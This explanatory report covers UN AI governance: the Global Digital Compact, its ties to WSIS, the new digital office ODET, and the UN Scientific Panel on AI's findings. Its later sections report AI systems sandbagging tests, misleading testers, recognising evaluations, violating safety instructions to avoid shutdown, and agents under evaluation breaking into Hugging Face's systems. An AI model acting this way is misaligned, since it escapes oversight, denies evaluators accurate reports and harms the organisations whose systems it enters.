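| 4. A network of UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data | Calls for partnerships and for the use of existing mechanisms | Weakened |
| 5. A global fund for AI | A request for financing options | Weakened |
| 6. A global framework for AI training data | Nothing specific to AI training data; Objective 4 covers data in general | Left out |
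| 7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on an office for all digital matters | Weakened |

"Adopted" means only that the Compact and the final report agree. Negotiators had largely settled the Compact's wording on AI by mid-July 2024, two months before the final report appeared, so any influence must have come earlier, through the interim report or the briefings that the members gave to governments that spring. The April draft of the Compact already contained a panel, a dialogue and a fund.

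Governments accepted the two proposals for assessing and discussing AI, but were reluctant to accept those that would need permanent staff or new money. As a result, the Compact addresses representation most and implementation least. The fourth recommendation, for a capacity-building network, has since been partly revived. According to a UN press release, Guterres said in 2026 that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network.

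### Does absence harm a country?

Developing countries supply the AI industry with rare-earth metals and content moderators. UNCTAD argues that if their governments are absent when others set the agenda, the rules may not address damage from mining or poor conditions in hardware factories. It adds that a small country has little leverage over a large technology company, which can do without its market. The Advisory Body thought that the main initiatives had already neglected some subjects that matter more outside the West, including access to computing power and the use of AI in war.

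But most of the seven initiatives are declarations that do not distribute money or control markets. A government that did not sign at Bletchley suffered no measurable loss. The Advisory Body's opportunity survey also suggests that other problems are more pressing. About 70 experts rated 13 barriers that make it harder for poorer countries to gain from AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Weak infrastructure came first, at 4.46, closely followed by lack of computing power. The lack of international governance and standards came last, at 3.71. That is still above the midpoint, and the question was about economic benefits, so the survey did not measure how exposed to harm a country is when it does not take part in these initiatives.

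Being absent from rule-making matters more when a small group's rules affect outsiders. The Advisory Body's example of successful soft law is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations became so widely accepted that a country can now damage its reputation by not complying, even if it had no part in drafting them. The AI initiatives in the count have not acquired that kind of influence. The only treaty among them, the Council of Europe's convention, binds only the parties that join it. For now, the absent countries face a risk more than actual harm, but their absence would be harder to correct once other countries had settled the rules.

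### Does fragmentation need the UN?

Guterres repeated the argument about fragmentation in New Delhi in February 2026, when he called for shared technical standards. He warned that without them, costs could rise, safety could suffer and global divides could widen (The Statesman, *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance*, 2026).

Other organisations already do much of this work. The International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the engineers' association IEEE all write AI standards, as does the UN's own ITU. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are meant to base their product rules on international standards where these exist. The agreement covers goods, but much of AI reaches its users as an online service, so trade law helps less with a chatbot than with a medical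 scanner. The Advisory Body proposed a "clearing house" where existing bodies could compare their standards, rather than having the UN write more. This is a modest role, and the standards bodies could arrange it among themselves.

Around the time of the Paris summit, researchers at Brookings went further and called efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such a complex and novel problem. They saw the variety of decentralised efforts as an advantage. Several bodies can try different approaches, and a mistake by one does not bind everyone. But this objection applies more strongly to a single regulator, such as the nuclear-style agency that Guterres and OpenAI's leaders had suggested, than to the Advisory Body's plan, which would have left the other initiatives in place.

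Supporters want the UN to link these efforts. In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital welcomed the Advisory Body's work as a possible opening for the UN to lead coordination in a "fractured ecosystem". The group was not a neutral observer, as it had supported the Advisory Body's members throughout the process. Many of the people the Advisory Body consulted also wanted the UN to be a place where existing initiatives could coordinate.

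Countries may also want their rules to differ, which is a harder problem for the argument. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, describes the rules as "fracturing along geopolitical fault lines" and says that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025. A UN meeting can help if two governments use different definitions because nobody has compared them, but it can do much less if each government wants an advantage for its own companies. The Advisory Body acknowledged the rivalry but mostly wrote about coordination as if such differences were typically unintended.

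### Is universal membership valuable in itself?

The Advisory Body argued that including every country is fair and leads to better rules. If inclusion is a matter of fairness, a seat is worth having even when it does not change the outcome, just as a vote matters to a citizen whose party loses. Many governments evidently see it this way. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that at the General Assembly in September 2026 Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". President Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI. Türkiye was not among the 118 countries that the other initiatives left out, so the wish for a UN process is not confined to those countries.

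The fairness argument is limited because UN seats belong to governments. A government that uses AI to watch its critics does not represent them when it attends a meeting in Geneva. This is partly why the Advisory Body wanted companies and civil society to take part.

The claim that universal membership produces better rules is harder to support. More members bring more knowledge of how AI fails in different languages and places, but also more disagreement. Mills reported that in November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved Russia's resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57. The example of the Financial Action Task Force suggests that a small group can agree first and win wider acceptance later. The Advisory Body itself accepted that selective groups were understandable early on, when countries were still experimenting.

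In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI and Digital Policy call the UN a "leading force" on AI, but they also regard the choice of Guterres's successor as critical. If they are right, keeping that position depends on who leads the UN as well as on its universal membership.

How many countries must agree for rules to be effective also depends on the kind of AI. In a footnote, the Advisory Body argued that bans on the most dangerous uses would be enforceable only if the whole world accepted them, but it added that the most advanced systems were becoming more expensive to build. If only a few countries can afford to build them, an agreement among those few would cover most of the immediate problem. The Advisory Body also noted that any given system becomes cheaper over time. In a few years, dozens of countries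 may be able to afford a capability that only two or three have today, and an agreement among the original few would then no longer be enough.

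## How does the Compact relate to the World Summit on the Information Society?

The United Nations already had a process for digital cooperation when governments negotiated the Compact. It began with the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, and it still has its own programmes, meetings and reviews. Governments promised in the Compact to build on WSIS, and in December 2025 they asked UN agencies to bring the two processes closer together. So far the agencies have mainly produced lists matching the commitments of one process to the activities of the other. AI governance has remained under the Compact.

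### WSIS and its institutions

In Geneva, governments adopted a declaration of principles and a plan of action for an "Information Society for all", according to ITU's *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents*. They could not agree on how to pay for connecting poorer countries or on who should govern the internet, and left both questions for Tunis.

CircleID's *WSIS+20* recounts that a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund, meant to help pay for the summit's goals, failed in 2009. It adds that on internet governance, governments settled for a discussion forum and a promise of "enhanced cooperation" among themselves. Two later working groups failed to agree on what that promise meant.

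WSIS now consists of several institutions, most of them based in Geneva:

- **The action lines** are eleven themes from the Geneva plan, numbered C1 to C11. C7 covers eight fields, such as health and agriculture, which brings the total to 18. UN agencies "facilitate" each line, which means that they bring together the people working on it and report on progress. ITU is responsible for infrastructure (C2) and security (C5), for example, and UNESCO for cultural diversity (C8) and ethics (C10).
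- **The Internet Governance Forum (IGF)** has met every year since 2006. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have grown up around it.
- **The WSIS Forum** is a yearly conference that ITU organises with UNESCO, UNCTAD and the UN Development Programme. Participants compare projects and look for partners.
- **The Commission on Science and Technology for Development** is a committee of 43 governments that reviews progress on WSIS. It reports to the UN's Economic and Social Council.
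- **The UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS)** is where about 40 UN bodies coordinate their digital work. ITU provides its secretariat.

The WSIS texts are no more binding than the Compact. WSIS has lasted because agencies built programmes on it and governments kept renewing it.

### The links in the Compact

In paragraph 5 of the Compact, governments reaffirm the outcomes of both summits. Four later paragraphs, which ITU reproduces, involve the WSIS institutions in implementing and reviewing the Compact. Governments promise to build on the IGF and the WSIS Forum when implementing it (paragraph 68), and ask the Commission to consider how it can contribute (70). They ask the Secretary-General to map who is doing what and include the map in the WSIS progress report (71). They also want the Commission, the IGF and the action line facilitators to contribute to the high-level review of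 the Compact (74).

All these roles are advisory. The General Assembly will conduct the review itself, in New York, based on a report by the Secretary-General. Governments also gave WSIS institutions no decisions to make about AI, since they created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as new bodies "within the United Nations".

The clauses did not make the relationship clear to everyone. In May 2025, eight months after UN members adopted the Compact, a policy brief from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, still described "considerable confusion" about how the Compact fitted with the UN's existing mechanisms.

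### The argument over duplication

The dispute began with Guterres's original proposal for a new Digital Cooperation Forum to oversee the Compact and connect the existing meetings. Komaitis (2024) wrote in *Digital Governance Needs the IGF* that the idea received "zero support" from the wider internet community during the public consultation. Governments left the forum out of the Compact.

The worry continued. When an early draft of the Compact appeared, Jordan Carter of the organisation that runs Australia's .au internet domain wrote on a public mailing list to welcome the absence of a new forum. Someone replied that the draft still set up an entirely new follow-up process, which would attract all the attention and leave the IGF "quite disempowered". The Canadian domain registry CIRA objected to the number of new UN-led initiatives in every version of the text and asked governments to strengthen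 the IGF instead.

The critics' argument was roughly that engineers and civil society groups have worked with the IGF and the Geneva agencies for two decades but have less access to the General Assembly in New York, which adopted the Compact. Ministers and donors have limited time and money, so a second process on the same subjects would draw both away from the first. Governments would then gain influence over digital policy and these groups would lose it, without governments ever having decided on that change.

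The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network of civil society groups, answered the Compact's critics on political grounds. Bot Populi's *The imperatives of digital governance today* reports the network's argument that existing arrangements had allowed large technology companies to dominate a once-open internet, and that governments needed a multilateral agreement to protect the public. Bot Populi also reports that Vint Cerf, who had signed the engineers' letter against the draft in July 2024, backtracked on 19 August in a letter he wrote to the negotiators as chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel.

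The other reply was that WSIS is too old to deal with current digital issues. Isabel De Sola, of the UN's new digital office, argued in June 2025 that AI safety, data governance and the platform economy were "hard to imagine" when governments negotiated WSIS. This is a good argument for giving the UN new tasks, but it doesn't show that every task needed a new body. It is strongest for the Scientific Panel, because no WSIS institution existed to assess scientific evidence on AI. It is weaker for the Global Dialogue, because the IGF already gave governments and others a place to talk.

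### The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies

Paragraph 72 came closest to realising the critics' fears. In it, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose an office to coordinate the UN's digital work. The General Assembly approved the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) on 24 December 2024. It replaced the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy on 1 January 2025, according to UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025).

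Komaitis set out the Secretary-General's plan shortly before the vote. The office would have about 20 staff and cost between 6 and 10 million dollars over 2025 and 2026. It would be in New York, with a small presence in Geneva, and would have five functions:

1. advise senior UN officials on trends in technology
2. act as a contact point for people outside the UN
3. organise policy discussions among governments and others
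4. coordinate digital work across the UN
5. support the follow-up to the Compact

Komaitis thought this was much the same job as the rejected forum's. Governments had also asked when the office's mandate would come up for renewal, and the Secretary-General had answered that its work on emerging technologies was "an ongoing function". Komaitis asked who could close the office if it failed, and suggested that the IGF's participants monitor its performance.

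His concern about accountability is partly justified. ITU answers to a council of elected member states, while ODET answers to the Secretary-General. But the General Assembly approves ODET's budget and could reduce it, so governments have some control.

The division of labour between ODET and ITU is clear for technical work. ODET advises, convenes and follows up on the Compact, including its decisions on AI, while ITU writes standards, trains people and runs projects. In a leaflet on its contribution to the Compact, ITU lists more than 100 AI standards, with 150 more in development, and a coalition of 31 partners that aimed to train 10,000 people in AI skills by the end of 2025. ITU has also organised AI for Good, a yearly summit in Geneva, since 2017.

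The Compact and WSIS overlap in how the UN coordinates its digital work. ITU runs the secretariat of UNGIS, of which ODET is a member. ITU and ODET also co-chair a separate Working Group on Digital Technologies, which oversees the UN's work on the Compact. The General Assembly's WSIS resolution of December 2025 did not resolve this overlap. It described ODET as facilitating "system-wide coordination on digital cooperation" and UNGIS as the mechanism for "programme coordination on digital matters", two roles that are hard to distinguish.

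### The twenty-year review

Governments reviewed WSIS in 2015 and again in 2025. Albania and Kenya led the second review, known as WSIS+20. It began with months of public consultation, which drew more than 100 written comments on the first full draft. Only governments could attend the final negotiations, which opened on 9 December.

According to CircleID, the talks came close to failing. Within two days, most of the draft's 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which mark disputed text. The chairs then tried a silence procedure, but governments objected to 55 paragraphs. The United States said it could not support the document and indicated that it might call for a vote. Leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. After another draft failed, the President of the General Assembly worked out the final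 compromise overnight.

On 17 December 2025, governments adopted the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), without a vote as resolution 80/173.

#### What governments agreed on AI

The section on AI takes up only four of the 127 paragraphs (84 to 87). In paragraph 84, governments "note" the Compact's approach to AI governance without adding to it. In paragraph 85, they repeat the Compact's wording on training, open models and computing power almost exactly. In paragraph 87, they note the work on the Scientific Panel and welcome the Global Dialogue.

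Only paragraph 86 sets a new task. In it, governments ask an inter-agency group on AI to map the UN's capacity-building programmes and fill the gaps, in part through a fellowship for government officials and research programmes. The group was to report to the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, held in Geneva in the same week as the WSIS Forum.

Elsewhere in the resolution, governments mention AI's effects on jobs and its growing demand for energy and water. They do not go beyond the Compact on testing advanced AI or limiting its risks. According to CircleID, the chairs deliberately kept controversial subjects out of the talks, and the chapters on issues such as AI mostly restate decisions governments made elsewhere. This left the Compact as the main UN text on AI governance and reduced the risk of two conflicting sets of commitments.

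#### How the resolution joins the two processes

Governments gave the agencies three main tasks:

- UNGIS had to prepare a joint "road map" for WSIS and the Compact by the Commission's 2026 session (paragraph 122).
- The action line facilitators must write a road map for each line by 2027. These should link the line to the Compact's commitments and to the Sustainable Development Goals, with possible targets and indicators (113).
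- The Commission, the IGF and the facilitators are to contribute to the 2027 review of the Compact. Governments encouraged that meeting to consider how well the two processes fit together (125).

CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* reports that in 2025 the Economic and Social Council recommended that facilitators integrate the Compact's commitments into the work of the action lines. The Council also wanted a road map to integrate them "into the WSIS architecture". The General Assembly later required only that the road map "strengthen coherence" between WSIS and the Compact. Governments therefore kept two linked processes instead of making the Compact part of WSIS.

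Governments have scheduled the next full review of WSIS for 2035, while the Compact provides for only one high-level review, in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Compact's future therefore depends more on what governments decide at that review.

#### The Internet Governance Forum

The Assembly's biggest institutional change was to make the IGF a permanent UN forum. Its mandate had been temporary, and governments had renewed it in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. UN staff estimated that the new arrangements would cost about 1.4 million dollars, including six posts, but warned that carrying them out would depend on having enough cash. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to propose a stable source of funding by September 2026.

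Few governments opposed making the IGF permanent, but they disagreed about their own role in it. According to CircleID, Russia and some developing countries wanted a separate track in which governments would negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF rejected this because it would have ended the equality between governments and other participants. The compromise is in paragraph 101, where governments ask the IGF to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that members of the Group of 77 were concerned that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made the decisions that affected them.

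Some who valued the old IGF were also displeased. The Internet Governance Project's *The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025) calls the forum's transformation the only notable part of the outcome and, as the title suggests, is sceptical of it. Permanence makes the IGF more secure than it was when critics feared that the Compact would push it aside, but it also ties the forum more closely to the UN, which is short of money.

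#### Reservations

Eight governments joined the consensus but recorded objections or reservations, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) shows:

| State | Main objections or reservations |
|---|---|
| United States | References to the Compact, the Summit of the Future and the Scientific Panel; the AI fellowship and research programme; wording on disinformation, gender and climate change |
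| Argentina | References to the Compact, the Pact for the Future and the 2030 Agenda; wording on gender and disinformation |
| Russia | The concept of "information integrity" and a digital role for the UN's human rights office |
| Iran | The human rights section and wording on gender and reproductive health |
| Saudi Arabia | Wording on gender-based violence and reproductive health; the undefined term "community networks" |
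| Israel | A reference to territories under foreign occupation |
| Ukraine | Criticism of unilateral sanctions |
| Nigeria | Terms on sexual violence and reproductive health, which it will interpret under its own laws and norms |

Only the United States and Argentina objected to references to the Compact itself. The American statement matters more for AI because its representative rejected the resolution's one new AI programme as "more bureaucracy". But the United States did not call for a vote and said it still supported multistakeholder governance of the internet.

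The Group of 77 and China accepted the resolution but thought it too weak. They regretted that it omitted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries carry more of the burden. They had also asked for a report on how automation and AI were affecting employment, but did not get one. India also regretted the omission of the principle, but said that the AI fellowship "could be a game-changer" for developing countries.

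### How the joining has worked in 2026

The agencies met their first deadline. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's regional commission for Western Asia led the early work on the joint road map, and UNGIS presented it to the Commission's consultation in Geneva on 21 April 2026, according to UNGIS's *Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026).

Governments were polite about the document but wanted more. In the automatically generated transcript from UNGIS (2026), Switzerland called it a "first version" and asked for a "2.0" with clearer responsibilities, deadlines and measurable results. The United Kingdom asked for much the same. Italy, speaking for the European Union, said the next step was "to move from mapping to implementation". Switzerland and Austria also wanted closer cooperation between UNGIS and the working group that ODET and ITU co-chair, which suggests that the overlap in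 coordination remained a problem.

Some comments showed that the old rivalry persisted. Portugal's representative thought the draft gave parts of WSIS a more central role than governments had agreed. ODET's representative pointed out that the draft listed the Global Dialogue's 2026 meeting in Geneva but not the one planned for New York in 2027. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, objected that the draft overlooked the national and regional IGFs, which it considered the cheapest way to involve people outside Geneva and New York.

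There is also a gap between the people involved. The Global Network Initiative's *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* observes that too many leading participants in AI governance seem unfamiliar with the history of WSIS or uninterested in it. A road map agreed among UN agencies will do little to change that.

#### Worked example: Objective 5

A table that ITU publishes, known as the matrix, shows what the joining means for AI. UNGIS prepared it by going through the Compact's commitments and assigning each to one or more action lines. The working group co-chaired by ODET and ITU then built on it in UNCTAD's *GDC Implementation Map* (2025), which adds the programmes and milestones that UN bodies reported for each commitment. For Objective 5, the results include:

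| Compact commitment | WSIS action lines | Examples of UN activities listed |
|---|---|---|
| General aims (55) | All | UNESCO and ITU's AI ethics observatory; AI training for judges |
| Scientific Panel (56a) | Infrastructure (C2), security (C5), ethics (C10) | AI for Good; ITU's symposium for regulators |
| Global Dialogue (56b) | C2, C5, C10 | AI for Good; UNESCO's forum on AI ethics |
| Common standards (58) | C2, C5, C10 | International AI standards summits in 2025 and 2026 |
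| Languages and cultures (59) | C2, C5, cultural diversity (C8) | UNESCO's plan for multilingual technology |
| Training and access (60) | C2, C5, C10, access to information (C3), capacity-building (C4), cooperation (C11) | ITU's AI skills coalition |

Linking existing activities to the Compact works well for standards and training. ITU was already writing AI standards and running courses, so governments can see from the links which agency to approach. The implementation map also includes some deadlines that outsiders can check, such as 31 July 2025 for holding an exchange on AI standards.

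The link between the Compact and WSIS works badly for the Scientific Panel. Agencies listed a summit, a meeting of telecoms regulators and a programme on smart cities under the commitment on the Panel, but none of these does the Panel's job of assessing evidence independently. The only milestone directly about the Panel is for the UN to provide it with a secretariat. The commitment's link to infrastructure, security and ethics doesn't give any WSIS institution authority over the Panel either.

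Almost any activity can count towards a broad commitment. UN bodies listed about 25 activities under the general aims of paragraph 55, including the UN staff pension fund's effort to have its own use of AI certified under an international standard. That may be good practice for the fund, but it contributes very little to international governance.

The matrix also omits paragraph 63, on financing AI capacity-building, although it covers paragraphs 55 to 62. Its classification is fairly loose. ITU's leaflet links all of Objective 5 to the action line on the "enabling environment" for technology (C6), which the matrix does not list for any specific AI commitment.

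The road maps due in 2027 could correct some of this, because facilitators are supposed to propose targets and indicators for each action line. For AI training, an agency could count how many officials completed a course and check whether their governments used what they learned. Indicators for the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue will be much harder to find, since the facilitators control neither.

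## How does the UN's scientific panel on AI work, and what has it found?

The Scientific Panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI for governments. The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a first brief, on AI agents, in September. Its main finding is that AI systems are improving faster than anyone can reliably test or control them. Governments cannot edit what the Panel writes, which makes it more independent of them than the UN's climate panel. It has not yet shown that it is equally independent of the AI industry.

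### Membership and mandate

The UN General Assembly laid down the selection procedure in resolution 79/325:

1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and opens a call for candidates.
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Those who become members have to keep doing so.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, taking account of expertise, region, gender and nominations by governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
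4. The Assembly appoints them for three years, in a personal capacity.

The first call for candidates, in autumn 2025, drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, despite an objection from the United States. They come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. On 3 March the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

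The limit on affiliations applies to each employer separately, so it does not cap the technology industry's total share of seats. Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

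The Panel must write one summary report each year and present it at the Global Dialogue. The Panel reviews existing research and does not run experiments. Between reports, it can publish briefs on any non-military subject. The co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly met for a briefing on the Panel on 19 June 2026, according to an automatically generated transcript from the United Nations (2026).

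The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary donations, which must be public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, have contributed. The Panel's staff wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without these contributions. At the high-level review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues. The review must take place by September 2028, before the first members complete their terms.

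The Panel's reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe what a policy has achieved but should not tell governments to adopt it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* does not always keep to this. It says that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which is awkward for a UN body that wants to be seen as neutral.

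### Comparison with the climate panel and the AI Safety Report

United Nations University (2025) notes that people often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The Panel more closely resembles the International AI Safety Report. The British government announced that report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and commissioned Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. A second edition followed in 2026.

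| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the General Assembly | From its member governments | From the British government |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change | Safety of advanced AI |
| Speed | One report a year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years per cycle | About one report a year |
| Role of governments in the text | None | Help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary | None directly; an international panel of experts advises the chair |

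Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this the climate panel's sharpest independence problem. A government can use the procedure to weaken a finding it dislikes, but it will then have trouble disputing the sentences it approved. The Scientific Panel doesn't need line-by-line approval from governments, so it can publish an unwelcome finding within months, but any government can then ignore that finding without contradicting itself.

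The Panel says that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and this independence was a deliberate choice. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the Panel and more influence over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it, but governments did not adopt this proposal.

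Governments also left the Panel without rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides how experts handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The Scientific Panel has to decide these matters itself. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague resolution. He adds that they did not want to place the secretariat in the UN's digital office, ODET, and preferred to draw on the UN's inter-agency group on AI. ODET coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, but does not direct the scientific work.

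The Panel and the AI Safety Report overlap most on the dangers of advanced AI, but their agreement there is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of its central claims. The Panel adds more on jobs, health, education, languages and human rights, which are outside the Safety Report's main subject.

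### The preliminary report

The panel's members wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member had to agree with every point. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue.

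Some errors reflect the panel's haste. Its members repeated the misleading version of the Advisory Body's figure, writing that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". They also wrote that security fixes to the Firefox browser had surged 1,000%, when the rise from 20 or 30 a month to 423 was at least 1,300%. Neither error affects the main conclusions, but more outside review would probably have caught both.

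#### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but AI changes so fast that conclusive evidence may arrive after the chance to use it has passed. The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma and cites the 2026 Safety Report for it. A government that acts early may restrict something harmless or miss the real danger, while one that waits may face damage it cannot undo. The Panel gives six reasons why good evidence is hard to get:

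- Developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do. They design most of the safety tests and largely choose which results government experts see.
- Models may have memorised the answers to published tests during training.
- Models now get almost perfect scores on many tests, so the tests no longer separate a very capable model from a better one.
- Models sometimes give their testers misleading answers about what they know or can do.
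- Some models can recognise a test, and may then perform worse on purpose so that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed.
- Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to test than chatbots, especially when several of them interact.

Governments could address the first problem by requiring independent tests, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. The others are largely scientific, and laws alone cannot solve them. The Panel suggests more realistic tests, better ways to examine what happens inside a model, and monitoring how systems behave after release. It considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

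For a government facing this dilemma, whether to act early or wait depends largely on which mistake it could reverse. A parliament can repeal a reporting requirement that turns out to be useless, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, after its release. The case for acting before the evidence is complete is therefore much stronger for some decisions than for others.

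#### Concentration

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. These figures leave out clusters that researchers don't know about, so China's share may be too low if operators there disclose less. They also show where the computers are, not who owns them. Investment is a rougher measure but gives a similar result for the United States, whose largest cloud companies invest about three times as much as the rest of the world combined.

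China produced about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025, though it had a much smaller share of the computing power. American institutions produced 59 of these models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies built 91% of them, which leaves most decisions about safeguards and release to private firms.

#### The speed of progress

The length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months, according to METR, an American organisation that tests AI. Length here means the time a human expert would need for the task. In METR's data, the doubling time was 6.6 months at first and has been 4.6 months since October 2024.

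The range matters because the growth compounds. In a year, the length grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four. If a system can do tasks that take an expert four hours, its successors a year later could do tasks of about 13 hours at the slower rate and 32 hours at the faster one.

The trend is well documented for software, but it is weaker evidence about work where success is harder to check, such as managing people. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel warned governments about developers who assess themselves, then relied on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. The criticism is fair for some of the Panel's material on hacking, which comes from Anthropic's own account of its Mythos model. But the Firefox figures come from Mozilla, which makes the browser and does not sell the model, and METR is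 not a developer.

#### Control and governance

The Panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers often set up such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it would in normal use. The Panel's conclusion is well supported because it does not depend on predicting a disaster, and a single method shown to work would refute it.

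The Panel also found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary promises by developers. Most operate at the company level. Few include any measurement of their effects, and some have no way of measuring them, so nobody knows how well most of them work.

Tucker and colleagues think the Panel should have built on existing instruments, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. They fear that calling existing rules unfit will encourage governments to improvise. Their example is an American export-control order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The Panel left itself open to this objection by saying little about how well any particular law has worked, even though it wrote that most of the necessary instruments already exist.

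#### Benefits and evidence gaps

The evidence of benefits is strongest for AI that performs one well-defined task. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, within a care network that could treat those who needed it. In a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, the effect of AI depended on the tool's design. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but worse in a later test. A version that gave hints instead of full solutions improved practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to learning.

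The Panel listed seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on single tasks will make whole economies more productive
- how AI will affect employment, especially for people starting their careers
- how much AI helps non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons
- AI's total use of energy, water and minerals
- the effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to the disposal of old hardware
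- whether the instruments for governing AI work
- how AI affects people and societies over a long period

Studies disagree about AI's effect on employment. American data showed a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Economic forecasts differ even more, too widely for a government to plan its budget around them. They range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply.

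The Panel will find it difficult to close the gap on weapons because it decided that its non-military mandate excludes the military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

### Developments since July 2026

Several of the Panel's figures went out of date within months. The Panel reported a best score of 88% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Panel also wrote that developers were reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) gives a higher figure for one company. The American employment gap for young workers has also grown, reaching 19% in *No Widespread Displacement*, an update by Brynjolfsson,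 Chandar and Chen (2026).

Testing has become harder too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. All these changes support the Panel's view that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, but they also show how quickly the figures in a yearly report go out of date.

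The biggest change concerns the risk of losing control of AI. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief to the incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

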